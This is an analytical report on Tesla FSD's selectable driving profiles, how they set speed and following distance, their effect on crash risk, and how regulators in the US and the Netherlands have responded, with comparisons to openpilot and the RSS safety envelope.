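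A driver's failure to intervene is even more ambiguous. Lambert would have chosen 65 km/h, but he did not correct his car before the police officer stopped him, so a system that treated silence as approval would have learned that 78 was fine. Corrections show the speed at which a driver objects, which can be well above the speed they prefer. If someone prefers 58 km/h in a 50 zone but only intervenes above 68, a system that speeds up until the driver intervenes would settle near 68. Tesla has not described its method. A system could do better by also using the speeds at which the same person drives by hand.

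The pedals could bias the evidence further. A driver who wants more speed can press the accelerator and leave FSD on, while braking turns it off, at least temporarily. If people avoid braking for that reason, the system will record more requests to speed up than to slow down. Drivers can easily change profiles in either direction, so those changes would be a more balanced signal, but each one also changes how the car uses its lanes and so does not isolate speed.

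It is also uncertain how much these corrections have to do with speed. Electrek quotes Musk as saying that parking at the destination is by far the biggest reason for interventions. Several owners who replied to Elluswamy named speed instead, including one in Australia who blamed wrongly recognised speed zones. Both claims could be true, because a driver who scrolls from Hurry to Standard corrects the speed without taking over, and it is unclear from Musk's remark whether Tesla counts that as an intervention.

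Tesla's system could learn how fast someone likes to drive and still never exceed a maximum that the person has set. Lambert points out that the car already has a speed warning with an adjustable threshold, which Tesla could let drivers turn into a hard limit. A limit would also protect the driver while the system is still learning, or if it has learned the wrong speed. One owner replied that Tesla should pay for the speeding tickets if it insists on choosing the speed.

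### How Tesla may implement the profiles

Tesla's 2021 profiles read like presets, each with a different following distance. By version 12.5.6, Tesla was using an end-to-end network, trained on millions of video clips, both in cities and on highways. Version 14.3.4 improved a stage of reinforcement learning and reduced "minor tailgating", according to the notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026). Tesla's manuals and these release notes do not explain whether or how the selected profile reaches the network.

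Tesla could be using style labels, as in StyleDrive, or reward weights, as in GIGAFLOW. It could also train one network without any style input and apply each profile's limits on speed and lane changes afterwards. Nothing in the release notes and manuals, including the word "assertive", is evidence that Tesla trains the profiles on style-labelled recordings.

Owners report that the maximum speed rises with the profile and that Hurry goes no more than 10 mph over the speed limit, both of which suggest an explicit cap. But in Magid's tests of a single version, Standard exceeded the limit by about 5 mph on the freeway and by 10 mph in the school zone, so the car does not always use one fixed margin. There may still be a higher maximum, with the network choosing a speed below it in both places.

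In November 2026, Musk criticised supervised fine-tuning, the practice of adjusting a trained model with further examples. He wrote that it should be part of the main training, as he said it already was at Tesla. This is weak evidence against Tesla fine-tuning a separate model for each profile, which TrajHF would require. However, he was not discussing the profiles, and his remark is too general to establish how they work.

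How Tesla implements the profiles affects what it could promise its customers. It could print each profile's speed limit in the manual if that limit is set explicitly outside the network, but not if the profile is only an input to the network, because then there is no explicit limit.

### A menu with public code

Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, shows what a fully disclosed menu looks like. It has three "personalities", named relaxed, standard and aggressive. In the planner code that comma.ai published in 2024, the distance the system aims for behind a car travelling at the same speed is

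gap = T × v + 6 metres

where v is the speed and T is 1.75 seconds for relaxed, 1.45 for standard and 1.25 for aggressive. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the gaps are 58.5, 49.5 and 43.5 metres. The aggressive personality also halves the planner's penalties on jerk and on changes in acceleration, so the car responds more sharply when the one ahead speeds up or slows down.

In openpilot, the driver sets the cruising speed separately from the style and starts each lane change with the indicator, so "Aggressive" means following more closely and reacting more sharply. In Tesla's manual, Hurry means driving faster and changing lanes more often, with no mention of following distance. A driver who switches from one system to the other can't assume that the assertive settings carry the same risks.

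Because the personalities are presets, none makes the car drive more assertively at junctions or overtake sooner. If comma.ai changes a preset value from 1.25 to 1.15 in an update, the change will be visible in the public code.

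## What an assertive profile does to crash risk

The effect of a profile on crashes depends partly on how many people select it. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found that people tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did, whereas early work on learned driving styles often assumed that people want an automated car to drive as they do.

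Fifteen students each drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session they rode as passengers through parts of the route in four cars. One car repeated the student's own driving, one repeated a different student's, and the other two repeated an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded. The students did not know that one of the cars was repeating their own driving. The researchers scored every drive for defensiveness, using measures such as headway and speed at junctions.

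The students gave their highest ratings to styles more defensive than their own (p = 0.012). They usually preferred the style they believed was theirs (correlation 0.86), but 46% to 67% of them, depending on the test drive, failed to identify their own driving. Someone who picks Hurry from a menu because it sounds like the way they drive could make the same mistake.

The evidence is weak. The statistical test treats about 60 ratings as independent although they came from 15 people, so the true p-value is probably higher. The difference was significant in only two of the four test drives. In one of the other two, the car meant to be defensive scored as less defensive than the average student, so anyone who wanted a calmer ride had few options. The simulator did not move, so nobody felt the car accelerate or brake.

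Other studies suggest that no single style suits everyone. Sajednia, Akash and colleagues note in *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* that the preferred style depends on the situation and on how much the user trusts the car. In research at the University of Michigan School of Information, riders gave safety ratings 8.9% to 13.8% higher when they thought the car was agreeable, conscientious or emotionally stable. These ratings measure how safe riders felt, which may differ from how safe they were.

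On real roads, many drivers choose a fast speed when they can set it themselves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body backed by American insurers, gave 40 drivers in the Boston area a car with adaptive cruise control for about four weeks. Some of the cars also had lane centring, which together with cruise control makes a Level 2 system. According to *Speeding Behavior While Using Adaptive Cruise Control and Lane Centering*, the probability of speeding was 77% in manual driving, 95% with cruise control and 96% with both functions. Drivers who sped exceeded the limit by an average of 6.1 mph in manual driving and about 7 mph with either system.

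The two findings are compatible because Basu and colleagues' students were passengers with no appointment to keep, while the Boston drivers were making their own journeys. In *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), IIHS suggests that the controls may have contributed to the speeding, because drivers could raise the set speed by 5 mph by pressing a button. A profile menu also changes speed in steps, but the manufacturer sets their size.

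### Stopping distance and headway

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × b)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and b the deceleration. Suppose the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and the car brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. From 65 mph (29.1 m/s), the car travels 44 metres before braking and 60 while braking, or 104 in total. From 85 mph (38.0 m/s), the distances are 57 and 103 metres, or 160 in total. The speed is 31% higher, and the stopping distance is 54% longer because the braking part grows with the square of the speed.

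The difference in impact speed is even larger. If an obstacle is 104 metres away, the slower car just stops in time. The faster one begins to brake 47 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 63 mph. On a town street, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 35 metres to stop. A car travelling at 78 km/h, the speed at which Lambert got his ticket, would still be going about 75 km/h after 35 metres.

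Suppose two vehicles are travelling at the same speed and the one ahead brakes. If the follower brakes equally hard, both need the same braking distance, so the gap between them shrinks only by the distance the follower covers during its driver's reaction time. To avoid a collision, the follower must then keep a headway at least as long as that reaction time, whatever the speed.

At 30 metres per second with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the follower travels 45 metres before it brakes. With a two-second headway, or 60 metres, it stops with 15 metres to spare. With a one-second headway, it hits the leader while both are still moving, at a relative speed of 10.5 m/s (38 km/h). An assertive profile that halves the headway can therefore turn a near miss into a crash at the same speed. The automated system or emergency braking may react faster than a person, so these figures apply when the car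 fails to respond and the driver has to brake.

### From speed to crash rates

Stopping distances do not show how often a driver will need to stop. For that, road-safety researchers compare accident counts before and after the speed of traffic changes. Göran Nilsson's power model describes the result as

accidents after = accidents before × (new mean speed / old mean speed)^k

Nilsson proposed exponents of 4 for fatal accidents and 2 for all injury accidents, based on physics. Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019) re-estimated them in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, using studies of changes in speed limits or their enforcement. Their best estimates are 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury accidents. The exponent for deaths should be higher than the one for fatal accidents, since a faster crash can kill more people.

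Elvik and colleagues also fitted an exponential model, in which the effect depends on the difference between the two speeds instead of their ratio:

accidents after = accidents before × e^(c × change in km/h)

with c at 0.08 for deaths and 0.06 for injury accidents. Both models fitted the data very well, but they diverge for large increases at high speed. The table applies them to speeds above 65 mph, where the number of deaths is set to 1.

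| Speed | Stopping distance | Deaths, power model | Deaths, exponential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 mph | 104 m | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 70 mph | 117 m | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 75 mph | 131 m | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 85 mph | 160 m | 4.4 | 13.1 |

At 85 mph, the exponential model gives three times as many deaths as the power model. Neither figure is reliable at that speed, because the estimates are most robust for starting speeds up to 95 km/h (59 mph). When Elvik and colleagues included faster roads, their calculation implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h (78 to 59 mph) would almost eliminate deaths, which they thought implausible.

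The models' estimates are closer for small changes in speed. IIHS used a common formula to estimate that the extra speed of the cruise-control users in its study, a little more than 1 mph in zones with a 55 mph limit, raised the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. The power model also gives about 10% for an increase of 1.1 mph from 63 mph, roughly the speeders' average speed in those zones. IIHS did not analyse actual crashes, and it points out that some of the cruise-control users may also have chosen a longer following distance.

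Either model is less certain to hold for a single car, because the underlying studies looked at changes in the speed of all the traffic, whereas a driver who selects Hurry changes the speed of one vehicle. Elvik and colleagues therefore re-analysed three Australian studies that compared the speeds of individual cars in crashes with those of other cars. Risk rose with speed much as it does in the models, perhaps slightly less steeply. But these studies did not control for who was driving, an objection raised by the road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer. Fast drivers may also take other risks, which a profile that raises only the speed would not add.

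Elvik and colleagues suggest that better safety equipment could make speed more important, because a car with modern brakes and stability control may just avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55, whereas an older car would have crashed at both speeds. Similarly, an automated car that reacts quickly could have fewer crashes than a human driver at every speed and still lose a good part of that advantage when it drives faster.

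### The supervising driver

The reaction time of 1.5 seconds is optimistic for some supervising drivers, because they first have to notice that the car is not going to respond and then decide to take over. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* summarises an experiment in which drivers braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than in manual driving when a Level 2 system ignored a braking vehicle ahead. Drivers who knew the system's limits and had experience with it could react about as quickly as in manual driving.

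An extra 1.5 seconds before braking lengthens the stopping distance from 104 to 148 metres at 65 mph and from 160 to 217 metres at 85 mph. It also makes the two-second headway from the earlier example too short.

Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control from an automated system. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) describes an analysis of 520 cases in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. The distributions have a long tail of slow drivers, so a margin designed for the average driver is too short for many others. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues) reports that people respond sooner in urgent situations and considerably later if they are holding a device.

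Most of these figures come from systems that let drivers do something else until asked to take over. Level 2 drivers should already be watching the road, so they ought to react faster, but they may get no warning. Warnings can also come too late. In real-vehicle tests for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars alerted the driver only about half a second before leaving the lane.

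*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator experiment with 30 people, offers little evidence that drivers compensate for an assertive profile by being more alert. Participants' reaction time averaged 3.12 seconds, and headway had no significant effect on it. The experiment involved conditional automation, so the result may not apply to a Level 2 driver who has chosen Mad Max.

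Drivers also tend to pay less attention when the car handles both steering and speed, as Level 2 systems do. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. People looked away from the road more with Level 2 switched on than in manual driving, by about half a standard deviation. They also spent more time on other tasks in simulators, but on real roads the difference was small and not statistically significant. Only eight studies measured such tasks, and in most of them researchers watched the drivers or restricted phone use.

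In a month-long study on ordinary roads, people using Volvo's Level 2 system were much more likely to check their phones or eat than when driving unassisted. IIHS reports in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that some drivers learned to satisfy the system's attention checks while doing other things.

Distraction and speed may also go together. The Drive's *Drivers Use Their Phones More When Speeding, IIHS Says* describes an analysis of nearly 600,000 trips recorded by insurers' apps, in which phone use on limited-access highways rose by 12% for every 5 mph over the limit. Speeding may not be the cause, since people who take one risk may take others, and a quiet road makes both easier. But if similar people choose the fastest profiles, some of the least attentive drivers will be supervising the system at the highest speeds. During a two-second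 glance at a phone, a car travels 58 metres at 65 mph and 76 metres at 85 mph. Tesla's decision to make driver monitoring less strict in faster profiles is therefore wrong, unless the company has evidence that these drivers pay more attention.

### What crash records can show

Crash records so far provide little evidence that Level 2 systems prevent crashes, whether or not drivers can choose a profile. *IIHS-HLDI research finds little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes* (2024) describes studies of BMW and Nissan cars up to 11 years old. Automatic emergency braking and collision warnings reduced crashes, but Level 2 added no clear benefit.

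The Nissan results show how easily such comparisons can mislead. Cars with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with no crash-avoidance features, and cars that also had Level 2 had 62% fewer. However, the apparent benefit of Level 2 was the same on slow roads, where people would rarely use it, and the differences were greatest in the dark. Cars with Level 2 were also more likely to have better headlights, which could explain much of the gap.

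The researchers did not know whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and none of these studies separates the profiles. To compare Hurry with Chill, they would need to know which profile was active in each crash and how far people had driven in each profile on each type of road. They would also have to account for differences between the drivers who choose each profile, ideally by comparing the same drivers on similar roads in different profiles.

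A manufacturer with a large fleet could collect enough data. If Chill matched the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres and Hurry had 20% more crashes, researchers would need roughly 360 million kilometres in each profile to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Fatal crashes are much rarer, so comparing them would require far more driving.

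David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called partial automation a convenience feature in 2024. WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) quotes him as saying that it can have a safety benefit but may also enable risky behaviour. The same profile could do both if the software keeps a steady gap while the driver looks at a phone.

### The case for an assertive car

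An assertive car can be safer than a timid one in some situations. Suppose a car joins a motorway lane at 80 km/h, 40 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 110 km/h. The vehicle behind would reach it in 4.8 seconds unless one of them changed speed. If the car accelerated harder on the slip road and joined at 105 km/h, the gap would take 29 seconds to close. The harder acceleration reduces the risk in this case, but the same profile might also accept a gap of 20 metres instead of 40. Crisp-Drive's aggressive setting was likewise better at merging in simulation and worse at giving way.

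Another argument is that a car should match the speed of the traffic around it. In *Speed and road safety*, Elvik (2014) reviewed the research and found that a wider spread of speeds is associated with more accidents, but concluded that it was not yet possible to model the relationship mathematically. Nobody can therefore use it to calculate whether keeping up with speeding traffic reduces a driver's risk more than the higher speed increases it.

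Even if matching traffic is safer, that is no reason to drive faster than everyone else. Suppose there are 20 vehicles per kilometre in one direction, all travelling at 70 mph. A car with a profile that follows the flow would neither overtake them nor be overtaken. At 65 mph, about 160 vehicles would overtake it each hour. At 85 mph, it would overtake about 480 each hour, and each of those passes is an opportunity for somebody to change lane at the wrong moment.

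The Australian studies of individual cars provide little support for the idea that slow driving is dangerous in itself. Crash-risk curves that rise steadily with speed fitted their data well, which would be unlikely if slow cars had a large extra risk. But the studies included few very slow cars. In one, the lowest speed group contained four cars, none of which had crashed.

People also worry that others will run into the back of a cautious automated car. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides some evidence against this by comparing Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, and other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often. The comparison does not measure how cautiously the cars drove, and Waymo's cars have no human supervisor. It does show that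 a car can leave others room in front without being hit from behind more often.

An assertive profile could also reduce interventions. A driver who finds the car too slow may press the accelerator or switch the system off, and each change of control is an opportunity for error. IIHS raises a similar concern that stricter speed limits in cruise control might discourage the riskiest drivers from using it, so they would lose the benefit of its longer following distances. This explanation is plausible, and a manufacturer could test it by recording what drivers do after they stop using a slow profile. But the number of interventions alone is a poor measure of safety, because a driver who has stopped watching the road also intervenes less.

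### People who did not choose the profile

The person who selects a fast profile saves time, but other people bear part of the risk. Magid's car drove past a school at 30 mph where the displayed limit was 20. Driving at 30 mph instead of 20 saves 11 seconds over a 300-metre zone. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car at 20 mph can stop in 19 metres. At 30 mph, the car reaches the child before the driver has begun to brake, with 2.25 times the kinetic energy it would have at 20 mph.

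An assertive car can put other drivers at risk by pulling into the gaps they leave. Suppose a driver is keeping a two-second headway at 30 metres per second, which is 60 metres, and a 5-metre car pulls into the middle of it. The driver's headway falls to 0.9 seconds, and they must slow down to restore it. If drivers do so every time, these manoeuvres will not appear in the car's crash record, so its manufacturer would also need to measure how often other road users brake because of the car.

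*The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety* concludes that speed limits are needed because drivers' free choice of speed is unlikely to produce the best outcome. The same argument applies to choosing a profile, perhaps more strongly, because a driver who picks a profile by name may not know how fast the car will go.

If many people select a fast profile, the speed of traffic as a whole changes, which is the situation the power model describes best. Suppose 20% of cars drive 10% faster and the rest don't change their speed. The mean speed rises by 2%, and the model predicts about 12% more deaths and 8% more injury accidents. If everyone drives 10% faster, it predicts 69% more deaths. When only some cars use the fast profile, they also add differences in speed, which are greatest when half of the cars use it and disappear when they all do. Research has found a weaker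 relationship between speed and accidents in towns than on rural roads, so the effects are probably smaller there.

Profiles that adjust to the traffic could amplify the change. In an invented example, human drivers travel at 110 km/h, Standard matches the average speed of all traffic, and Hurry drives 5% above that average. If humans drive 50% of the cars, 30% are in Standard and 20% are in Hurry, the average settles at 112 km/h. If humans drive only 20%, 50% are in Standard and 30% are in Hurry, it settles at 119 km/h. The cars in Standard would then travel 9 km/h faster than the human drivers, although their users hadn't chosen to go faster. A fixed maximum speed would stop this drift, as would any adjustment towards the posted limit.

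### A fixed safety envelope

Developers can limit the risk by putting the same boundary around every profile. A well-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its rule for following another vehicle sets a minimum gap that is long enough even if the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

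minimum gap = v × r + ½ × a × r² + (v + a × r)² / (2 × b) − u² / (2 × B)

Here v is the speed of the following car, u the speed of the leader, and r the follower's response time. The rule assumes that the follower may accelerate at up to a before it responds and then brakes at no less than b, while the leader brakes at no more than B. The first three terms add up to the follower's stopping distance, and the last is the leader's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

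Inside this boundary, the style can vary. Chill might stay 30 metres further back than the rule requires, while Hurry might keep only the minimum distance and accelerate harder on an open road. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that cars following the RSS rules do not collide in the direction of travel. It also translates the formal model into program code in a way that preserves the proof.

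The proof holds only if the assumptions do, and somebody has to choose the numbers. The values below are invented, with both vehicles travelling at 30 metres per second:

| Assumption | Cautious values | Assertive values |
|---|---|---|
| Response time (r) | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Acceleration before responding (a) | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Follower's braking (b) | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Leader's hardest braking (B) | 8 m/s² | 7 m/s² |
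| Resulting minimum gap | 103 m | 31 m |

Both gaps are provably safe under their own assumptions, although one is more than three times the other. If the leader actually brakes at 8 m/s², the follower with the assertive values would need 39 metres in the worst case, 8 more than it has. Very cautious values have a drawback too, because other drivers will keep moving into a 103-metre gap and the car will have to keep falling back.

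The choice of values is therefore partly a decision about how assertive cars may be. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as separating acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving, and says these notions depend on what a particular society accepts. If a developer gives each profile its own values, the envelope no longer protects people equally from all of them. StyleDrive's adjusted score has this problem, since its time-to-collision limit is lower for aggressive clips. A developer who wants a fixed envelope has to use the same values for every profile.

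An envelope also covers only what the car detects. If the system doesn't detect a stopped lorry, it can't calculate a minimum gap, and the supervising driver has to react instead. That is a reason to base some limits on the human's reaction time as well as the computer's. The following-distance rule also doesn't limit speed on an empty street, so an envelope needs separate rules for hidden areas and maximum speed.

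Some commercial fleets already use a hard limit on speed. Truck News' *Fleets cite safety, financial gains with intelligent speed assist* describes systems that reduce acceleration when a vehicle would exceed the posted limit or a set margin above it. Western Express, an American haulier, reported 53% fewer speeding violations in the first year of a trial that began with 100 lorries. New York City tried the technology on 400 vehicles with a margin of 11 mph, which would allow 36 mph on a street with a limit of 25. As with RSS, people set the boundary that the technology enforces, and so decide how much risk it allows.

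## What regulators allow a profile to do

American and European regulators deal with driving styles at different stages. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator usually acts after a feature is on the road. In Europe, an authority must approve a system like FSD before the public can use it. Regulators in both places have had to decide whether a driver may select a setting that breaks traffic law.

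### A setting that became a defect

At an all-way stop in the United States, every driver has to stop completely before entering the intersection. Early versions of FSD could roll through at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) instead. Tesla described how this worked in Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The car rolled through only if all seven of these conditions held:

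- The driver had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The system detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient on the approach.
- Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function. The company met with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022, decided on the recall on 20 January and filed the report on 27 January. Tesla removed the function with a software update, so owners didn't have to visit a workshop.

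Accounts of the rolling stop differ on when it began and which profiles used it. According to the filing, Tesla introduced the function on 20 October 2020, a year before it released the first named profiles. The profile condition therefore either describes the function as it worked by 2022 or refers to some earlier setting. Neither the filing nor Tesla's recall page for owners names a profile. InsideEVs reported on-screen definitions that mention rolling stops under Average and Assertive but not Chill, so reports that link the function to Assertive alone are probably wrong.

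The function was a defect even though it worked as Tesla intended and the driver had chosen it. American law defines vehicle safety in terms of unreasonable accident risk, which can come from a car's design as well as from a fault in it. Tesla acknowledged in the filing that entering the intersection without a complete stop may increase the risk of collision. It did not name any federal vehicle standard that the function violated, and the law does not require a crash to have happened first.

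The function worked only if the driver enabled it, but Tesla estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. This included cars whose owners always drove in Chill, because the defect was the availability of the option.

The risk was arguably small, because the car was moving at little more than a jogging pace, on slow roads, with nobody detected nearby. But three of the seven conditions depend on what the system detects, and a complete stop is most useful when the system has failed to detect something. At 5.6 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 4.2 metres to stop. If the system fails to detect a pedestrian on a crossing just past the stop line, the driver will probably notice too late. A complete stop gives the driver a moment to check the crossing before the car moves. If the car brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s², stopping adds only about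 1.25 seconds to the trip, plus the time the car spends standing still.

The recall is a limited precedent because Tesla made it voluntarily and no court tested the reasoning. But the same reasoning seems to apply to speed. A profile designed to exceed the speed limit also breaks traffic law at the driver's request, and higher speeds make crashes more frequent and more severe.

Speeding might be distinguished from the rolling stop because drivers have long been able to set cruise control above the limit, and regulators have accepted this. But cruise control drivers choose the speed themselves, while FSD's current profiles set it once the driver has selected a profile. In this respect the profiles are closer to the rolling stop, where the car made the decision at each intersection. Another distinction is that a stop sign has only one correct response, whereas most traffic exceeds the limit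 by a little some of the time. That could justify a tolerance of a few miles per hour, but hardly 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the speed at which Lambert got his ticket.

### NHTSA's questions about Mad Max

Soon after Tesla released Mad Max in October 2025, drivers posted videos of it exceeding speed limits. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* describes one in which the car was doing 84 mph in a 65 mph zone. The driver, Sawyer Merritt, said the profile would not go above 85. This is one user's account, and nobody has published a systematic test of the profile.

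NHTSA responded that it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information. It added that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for driving and for obeying traffic law (Shepardson, 2025, *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode*). Such contact falls short of a formal defect investigation, and NHTSA did not say in its statement whether it considers the profile unsafe.

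Tesla, meanwhile, had reposted a user who praised Mad Max for weaving through traffic "at an incredible pace" and recommended the mode to anyone running late. After promoting the mode this way, Tesla can't easily claim that speeding in it is purely the driver's choice.

A car can have a defect even when the driver is responsible for how it drives. Drivers were responsible for stopping at stop signs in 2022, and Tesla still recalled the rolling stop. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 because the controls on Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, were insufficient to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall.

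The 2023 Autopilot recall is relevant to Tesla's later decision to relax driver monitoring in FSD's faster profiles, although Autopilot and FSD are different products and the recall doesn't show that anything is wrong with FSD. If weak checks on attention can be a defect, a setting that both raises the speed and weakens those checks deserves at least as much scrutiny as the speed alone.

### The traffic-violation investigation

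News reports about Mad Max often mention a separate investigation into FSD's traffic violations. NHTSA opened it on 7 October 2025, eight days before Tesla released the profile. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.9 million cars and 58 reports, which describe 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

Most of the reports concern two kinds of mistake. In the first, the car enters an intersection against a red light. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report about this, plus six crash reports from Tesla, four of which involved injuries. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since addressed the problem. In the second, the car enters a lane meant for oncoming traffic, for example during a turn or by crossing a double yellow line. NHTSA had 18 complaints, two crash reports and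 two media reports about this.

There is no evidence that an assertive profile caused any of these violations. Mad Max can't have caused the original 58, because it did not exist yet, and NHTSA does not mention any other profile. Tesla's 2021 profiles affected how the car responded to yellow lights, so a profile could in principle make it enter an intersection late. But in at least some of the red-light crashes, the car had apparently come to a complete stop and then driven off while the light was still red, which looks more like misreading the signal than assertive driving.

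NHTSA may not find out which profiles were active in the incidents it asked Tesla about. It had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports by December 2025, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). For each incident, NHTSA asked for 33 details, including the software version, the map data, and whether the owner had bought FSD, subscribed or was on a free trial, but not the selected profile. It also asked how far people had driven with FSD on and off, but not how far in each profile, so the answers would not let it compare the crash rates of Chill and Hurry. It did request vehicle logs and recordings of the centre display, which may show the profile in individual cases.

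NHTSA also did not include speeding among the violations it listed when defining the alleged defect. The list covers red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railway crossings. If the agency eventually orders changes, they may therefore leave each profile's speed as it is.

NHTSA is mainly examining whether the driver had a fair chance to intervene. In its opening document, it says that the driver remains fully responsible at all times and that it will investigate whether unexpected manoeuvres pre-empt the driver's supervision. It later asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash. An assertive profile could also leave the driver less time to intervene, but NHTSA would need the profile data to examine this.

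The investigation still appears to be a preliminary evaluation, the first stage. In March 2026, NHTSA gave Tesla until 17 April to finish answering the question about individual crashes. That month, NHTSA also upgraded an FSD investigation concerning poor visibility, which Electrek lists as a separate case. Digital Trends' timeline of official actions, which runs past October 2026, includes the visibility upgrade but no upgrade or closure of the traffic-violation case.

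A more recent complaint does concern speed. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, which it summarises in *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The petitioner supplied three videos, and no crashes are on record. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate. NHTSA answered the complaint about Mad Max by pointing to the human behind the wheel, but it could not do so here because a robotaxi passenger is not the driver. If it decides that speeding past a school is a defect in a robotaxi, Tesla will find it harder to defend the same behaviour by Magid's car in the Standard profile.

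### How the Netherlands approved FSD

European countries normally approve systems like FSD under UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 driver assistance. FSD did not fit the existing rules, so the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026 through a procedure for new technology. Under this procedure, the applicant has to show that the system is at least as safe as the rules require. The approval is provisional and at first applied only in the Netherlands, although other EU countries may recognise it.

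The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), lists the main departures from current law. FSD lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on all kinds of road, while the existing rules allow this only on motorways. FSD can also set what Traficom calls a contextual speed, which means the car adapts to the speed of surrounding traffic when the system is unsure of the speed limit or has detected it inaccurately. Some other exemptions were needed because the rules are written for systems with separate functions for separate tasks, and an end-to-end system has no such division.

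RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes its tests, which took more than 18 months and included over 1,000 runs on test tracks and public roads. The authority also compared European driving data from cars with FSD and recent Teslas without it, and checked Tesla's statistics itself. It concluded that strict monitoring of the driver makes FSD at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems. Since the approval, Tesla has had to report on the system monthly instead of yearly.

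RDW published this account after a parliamentary debate in June 2026. By then, nearly 40,000 Dutch cars with FSD had covered about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". RDW does not define a relevant incident, but the phrase is very unlikely to mean that there were no crashes, since ordinary drivers would have had about 29 police-reported crashes over that distance at the average American rate. It is also unclear whether FSD was on for all 24 million kilometres. Even if there were no serious incidents, the true rate could be as high as one per 8 million kilometres, at the 95% confidence limit. RDW doesn't report results by speed setting, so its account is not evidence that the system is equally safe at each one.

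The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, urged governments not to recognise the approval yet. Its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) argued that nobody had published evidence of a safety benefit beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU cars must already have. ETSC also objected that drivers can set the system to exceed the speed limit, and that Europe has no independent body to investigate crashes involving such systems. The letter predates most of the experience on Dutch roads, but RDW's published figures don't resolve these objections.

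### A percentage in place of a profile

According to InsideEVs, which cites people who took demonstration rides, the European version apparently has a maximum speed and a speed offset instead of the American profiles, which range from Sloth to Mad Max.

According to Traficom, the car could not exceed 120 km/h on a motorway, whatever the offset. On other roads, Tesla's cut in the maximum offset from 50% to 10% makes the most difference where the limit is high:

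| Detected limit | Highest speed at +50% | Highest speed at +10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 120 km/h | 88 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 150 km/h | 110 km/h |

These are ceilings, and the car may drive more slowly. If the motorway cap was the only other restriction, the old setting allowed a higher speed on an ordinary 100 km/h road than on a motorway. Lambert's 78 km/h in Standard exceeded even the old European ceiling for a 50 km/h road.

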